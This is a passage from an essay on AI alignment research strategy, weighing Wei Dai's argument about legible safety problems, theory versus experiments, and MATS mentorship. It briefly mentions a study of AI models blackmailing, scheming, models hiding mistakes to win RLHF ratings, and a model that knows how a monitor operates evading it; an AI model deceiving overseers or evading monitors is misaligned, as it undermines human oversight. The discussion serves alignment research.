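Companies also adopt ideas from outside. Anthropic's mentors, for example, now offer projects on AI control, a field that Redwood Research helped start. Practical use is therefore a good reason for fellows to have contact with companies, but a weaker reason for company employees to supervise a large share of newcomers.

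The rapid-response method also illustrates the case against such work. Under its safety policy, Anthropic could not release a model with these capabilities without strong safeguards, so a fellow who improved the safeguards presumably also made the release easier.

### Wei Dai's argument about deployment

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) turns this worry into a general argument. By "legible" problems, Dai means those that company leaders and policymakers understand. His argument has five premises:

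1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while a problem they understand is visibly unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while problems they don't understand are unsolved.
3. Solving the problems they understand therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the obscure problems.
5. Some of the obscure problems could cause an existential catastrophe.

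If these are all true, work on well-understood problems has low or even negative expected value, much like work on making AI more capable. Obscure problems are a better choice if they are equally tractable. Dai thinks making an obscure problem widely understood is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

A small model makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Suppose a company will have an AI worth deploying in C years. Researchers will solve the well-understood problems in L years and the obscure ones in O years. On Dai's premises, the company deploys after

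D = max(C, L)

years, and the world then lives with unsolved obscure problems for O − D years. If C is 4, L is 7 and O is 10, the company deploys in year 7 and the dangerous period lasts three years. If extra experimenters reduce L to 5, the company deploys in year 5 and the dangerous period grows to five years. If someone instead gets leaders to understand the obscure problems, the company waits until year 10 and there is no dangerous period.

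Dai's examples of problems that delay deployment include models that help terrorists build bioweapons. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards address that problem, so the rapid-response method is among the clearest cases of work he would worry about. One reader said the essay made them care slightly less about protecting against AI-assisted bioweapons. But if Anthropic would have released the model on the same date without the method, the method made the world safer.

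Dai left examples of obscure problems out of the original essay because he expected most readers to dismiss them. One example from the discussion concerns corrigible AI, which accepts correction from people. Even if such an AI had reached the right answers to hard moral questions, the people in charge could replace them with wrong ones. A commenter thought that most philosophical problems could wait until someone had built a corrigible AI. If so, fewer obscure problems must be solved before deployment than Dai believes, and his argument is much weaker.

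John Wentworth was less worried about the timing. He thought that people often solve well-understood problems in ways that make obscure ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. One plausible reason is that a model can also get high ratings by hiding its mistakes.

### Would companies wait?

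Several commenters rejected the premise that leaders hold back an AI when they understand what is wrong with it. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Everyone could understand what had gone wrong, but that doesn't seem to have stopped the deal.

If companies deploy as soon as they have something worth deploying, then D equals C, which is year 4 in the example above. Reducing L from 7 years to 5 then has no effect on the deployment date, but it shortens the time the world spends with well-understood problems unsolved from three years to one, so the research that did harm under Dai's premises does good in this case.

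Dai replied that his argument still works if one replaces "legible" problems with problems that are likely to delay deployment. This revision is fair, though it makes the argument apply to much less of what fellows do. It covers safeguards that a company's own policy requires before a release, but hardly covers the study of subliminal learning, since no company was waiting for that result before releasing a model.

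Dai had the idea when he noticed he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic, although he had often said he wanted more philosophers in alignment. One commenter thought Carlsmith's move was a poor example because Anthropic was very unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre written specification of how it should behave. The commenter argued that without Carlsmith, the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

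Another commenter suggested that someone could think about obscure problems and then join Anthropic to explain them to its employees. Dai called this a good point and hoped Carlsmith would do so. Former fellows could do the same if they had learned about such problems before or during the fellowship.

Habryka doubts that this works, based on his experience of the field. He believes that jobs at frontier companies have pressured huge numbers of people to understate how difficult and dangerous the problem is, though he gave no figures. Anthropic did publish its fellows' blackmail study, but that study's result is dramatic and easy to explain, so its publication isn't good evidence that a company would listen to an employee whose concern takes a year of studying philosophy to understand.

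The blackmail study also shows how hard it is to sort research into Dai's categories. Scheming by AI may be familiar to alignment researchers but still obscure to a government minister. If so, an experiment that demonstrates it is the kind of work Dai recommends. One commenter suspected that the real disagreement was about what leaders understand. Many experimenters study problems that they think leaders do not yet understand but will as models improve, and they think researchers should have solutions ready by then. Dai is less hopeful that leaders will ever notice the philosophical problems by themselves.

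Dai added that work on a problem can go from helpful to harmful once leaders understand the problem, and that researchers should then change topic instead of following institutional momentum. Fellowships may make changing topic harder, because a company that hires a fellow for work on jailbreaks will probably want more of it, and the fellow may later mentor others on the same subject.

### Problems that depend on other problems

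In a footnote, Dai gives a counterargument based on the views of Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI. We may have to learn how to align current AI systems before we can align systems much more capable than us. If so, work on a well-understood problem also helps solve an obscure one.

Solving the well-understood problems sooner helps less than it seems to. Suppose researchers can start on the obscure problems only after solving the well-understood ones, and then need three more years. If they solve the well-understood problems in year 5 instead of year 7, they solve the obscure ones in year 8 instead of year 10. But on Dai's premises, the company also deploys its AI in year 5 instead of year 7, so the dangerous period between deployment and solving the obscure problems still lasts three years. If the company won't have an AI worth deploying until year 8, however,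 the same speedup shrinks the dangerous period from two years to none. Christiano's point is therefore strongest when limited capability, rather than unsolved safety problems, delays deployment.

Dai would also ask Christiano whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Looking for such problems is reasonable advice for a philosopher but less useful to a fellow whose main skill is running experiments.

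In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano stands by his reasons for working on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, but he does not consider all RLHF research good and rejects the vague idea that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. He also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the commenter saw as little more than GPT-3 with RLHF. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The figure is a guess, and another company might soon have released a popular chatbot trained by imitation. Still, the case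 is a reason to take seriously the possibility that alignment research speeds up AI. It did so here by making a product more attractive, which can happen even if leaders never wait for safety problems to be solved.

### The streetlight objection

The streetlight objection is named after a joke about a man who loses his keys in the dark and looks for them under a lamp because he can see there. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen applies it to people who discuss only what is neatly empirical or mathematical. Minds are large, their parts depend on each other, and we lack the concepts to describe much of what goes on in them. Ordinary science could eventually lead to an understanding of minds, but he thinks it is too slow.

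He compares current alignment research to ancient Greeks' efforts to reach the moon. Most of today's leading research is like drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability research is like learning to grind stone, which might one day lead to lenses and telescopes. Steering models through their activations is like mixing substances at random, which might eventually produce an explosive and then rocket fuel. Most agent foundations work is like mathematicians playing around. They will develop the calculus that a moon landing needs, but only after a very long time.

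By this standard, moving fellows from Anthropic's mentors to theorists wouldn't solve the problem. Benson-Tilsen wants people to invent complete designs for a safe AI, find the fundamental reason each one fails, and do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He says mentors should give firm but very abstract advice, so that newcomers can find their own ways of thinking. This is very different from having mentors pitch projects at a session, or from ARC's practice of choosing projects that fit its agenda. He warns that people who follow his advice will find less money, fewer jobs and fewer mentors.

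Yet he values some experiments highly because they make the risks of AI easier for others to understand. He thinks very good work of this kind may be worth much more at the margin than alignment research proper, because it helps slow the development of more capable AI. He and Dai could therefore both welcome a company mentor's project that demonstrates a neglected danger, even if it brings nobody closer to a solution.

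*The Field of AI Alignment* is another essay that accuses the field of streetlighting. One commenter agreed that most research on current models fits the description, but called dismissing the whole field a "nirvana fallacy", the mistake of rejecting something useful because it falls short of an ideal. The commenter recalled that older researchers in language and vision had insisted neural networks were missing the true essence of language, but the networks overtook their methods.

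The comparison is a good reason not to trust theorists' sense of what is essential. But developers of language models could fail thousands of times and try again, and everyone could see when a translation was bad. If a powerful AI deceived its developers, they might not notice in time, and they might not get another try.

### Shallow projects and concern about the risk

Habryka and the commenter who is probably Richard Ngo both criticize MATS, but for different reasons. Habryka thinks its fellows lack concern about the danger to human survival. The commenter thinks they lack a determination to understand how intelligence works, and sees concern about the danger as only sometimes a good sign of that determination. The commenter cited Tom Ringstrom as someone attempting deep and rigorous work, despite believing that Ringstrom's core assumptions were wrong. Habryka then said that concern about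 the risk mattered less to him across the field as a whole than in people he might hire.

Motivation matters more if fellows go on to work where the incentives favour making AI more capable. Another commenter had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with recruiting from 2018 to 2020. This person's most obvious effect on anyone was to interest a workshop participant in AI safety, and a few months later that participant took a job improving capabilities at OpenAI.

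Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier companies, while 22% work on safety at for-profit companies of all kinds. Habryka would not count all of that safety work as beneficial. He thought Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as aligned in late 2025 as whatever Anthropic was developing, and as likely to be safe if scaled up to superintelligence, but he offered no test results. Kidd, who thinks Anthropic's safety work has some value, wanted more people doing such work on models from both Anthropic and Kimi K2's developer.

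### Do lessons from current models carry over?

The value of experiments depends heavily on whether their results will hold for much more capable systems. The blackmail appeared in more than one company's models, while subliminal learning needs a shared base model and may depend on LoRA. Neither result shows what would happen after a large jump in capability.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay doubted that anyone at Anthropic could offer a scientific theory that justifies extreme confidence in its techniques working on future models. The commenter was also not sure that anyone there had claimed they could. Abram Demski has a more specific worry, that intelligent agents can deliberately break observed patterns. For example, a monitor might catch every current model that tries to sabotage its work and still miss a later one that knows how the monitor operates.

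People who expect AI to take over alignment research need the lessons of today's experiments to carry over only to the first systems that can do that research reliably. Benson-Tilsen needs an approach that works for AI in general. Two researchers can therefore agree about how far a result generalizes and still disagree about whether that is far enough.

Researchers could get better evidence by writing down, before a company trains its next model, which safeguards they expect to keep working and which kinds of misbehaviour they expect to appear, and then checking whether they were right. Accurate predictions over several generations of models would strengthen the case for experiments. They would not rule out Demski's worry, since the first model able to fool its testers might also seem to confirm the predictions.

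### How much time remains

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares (2022) distinguishes research that many people can do at once from research that has to happen in sequence. A hundred people can observe the behaviour of current models in parallel. Work that needs a good theoretical framework is more sequential, and in the worst case a new generation of researchers has to grow up with a half-finished framework before anyone can complete it.

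Let S be the years of work that must happen in sequence, P the researcher-years that people can divide among themselves, and n the number of researchers. The time to finish is then

T = S + P/n

Suppose that an experimental program has S = 1 and P = 400. With 100 researchers it takes five years, and with 200 it takes three. A theoretical program with S = 10 and P = 100 takes 15 years with 20 researchers and 12.5 with 40. If dangerous AI is five years away, no number of extra theorists can finish in time. If it is 13 years away, doubling their number makes the difference between finishing and failing. (All of these numbers are invented.)

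Short timelines therefore favour experiments, but not every experiment is a good idea. If a project brings powerful AI forward by two years, theorists lose two years that extra staff can't fully replace. Benson-Tilsen hopes that a still unknown approach would solve alignment within about 50 years. This fits his view that stopping capabilities research is more important than solving alignment, and that making humans more intelligent is a better investment.

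The rapid changes that employers described to MATS in late 2025 suggest that a research plan that needs ten years of sequential work is risky. But AI that can run experiments may also be able to do some of the theory, which would shorten that time. Theorists who start now could help by working out which questions such systems should answer.

### Can theory progress without experiments?

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Raemon and Kwa, 2023) describes a theoretical project that went badly. Kwa worked with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was "pretty underwhelmed" with the output, although he learned to think more concretely about cognition. The researchers severely lacked feedback because the project didn't produce enough concrete problems to work on and it wasn't clear how it would help. Kwa attributed this to the team's inexperience, Soares's somewhat eccentric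 methods and difficulty communicating with him, so the case is better evidence about one project than about theory in general.

Theorists can get feedback on their proofs without training a model. Other mathematicians can check Nayebi's proofs about corrigible agents, for example, but they can't check in the same way whether his definition of correction is the one we need. Theorists have the most trouble getting feedback when they are still choosing what to prove.

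Some theorists have found partial substitutes for experiments. ARC can test its algorithms against sampling on an actual neural network. Benson-Tilsen also gets feedback by breaking proposed designs, but someone who shares the designer's blind spots will miss the same flaws.

One commenter on Dai's essay blamed the agent foundations tradition for making people so afraid of advancing capabilities that they stopped thinking about alignment in new, concrete ways. Another replied that studying agents seemed more important than ever, now that a single language model contains many possible agents. Both could be right, since language models give theorists something to test their ideas on. Kidd expects demand for Connectors to rise as AI agents make such testing easier.

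### One more theorist or one more experimenter

Someone can believe that experiments matter more than theory and still think the field should add a theorist next. Suppose that each doubling of the number of researchers in an area adds the same amount of value. The total value is then

V = a_E ln n_E + a_T ln n_T

where n_E and n_T are the numbers of experimenters and theorists, and a_E and a_T describe how important each kind of work is. One more experimenter adds roughly a_E/n_E, and one more theorist a_T/n_T. In a field with 90 experimenters and 10 theorists, a person who considers experiments five times as important would value the next experimenter at 5/90, or about 0.06, and the next theorist at 1/10. That person should add the theorist. The experimenter is the better choice only if experiments are more than nine times as important.

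This argument is a more precise version of MATS's reason for choosing mentors partly for variety, and theory's share of the program is roughly in the range where it matters. But returns may not diminish this way. Benson-Tilsen complains that few people study the important questions and that others don't build on what they learn. If theorists work mostly alone, the tenth may contribute as much as the first, and theory's small share would not be a reason to prefer it. Experimenters may also benefit from having more colleagues, since they share tools and check each other's results.

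Coding agents make an extra experimenter less valuable if that person would mainly have carried out other people's plans, but not if they have good judgment. Kidd also thinks there are enough promising agendas, including control, scalable oversight and cooperative AI, to absorb many more researchers. The number of existing experimenters may therefore make their work look more crowded than it is.

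There are probably a few more good theorists whom MATS could admit, since about half of the theory applicants whom streams ranked for summer 2026 got no offer, though some of them may have preferred experiments. To admit more theorists, MATS would have to find the money and the mentors' time.
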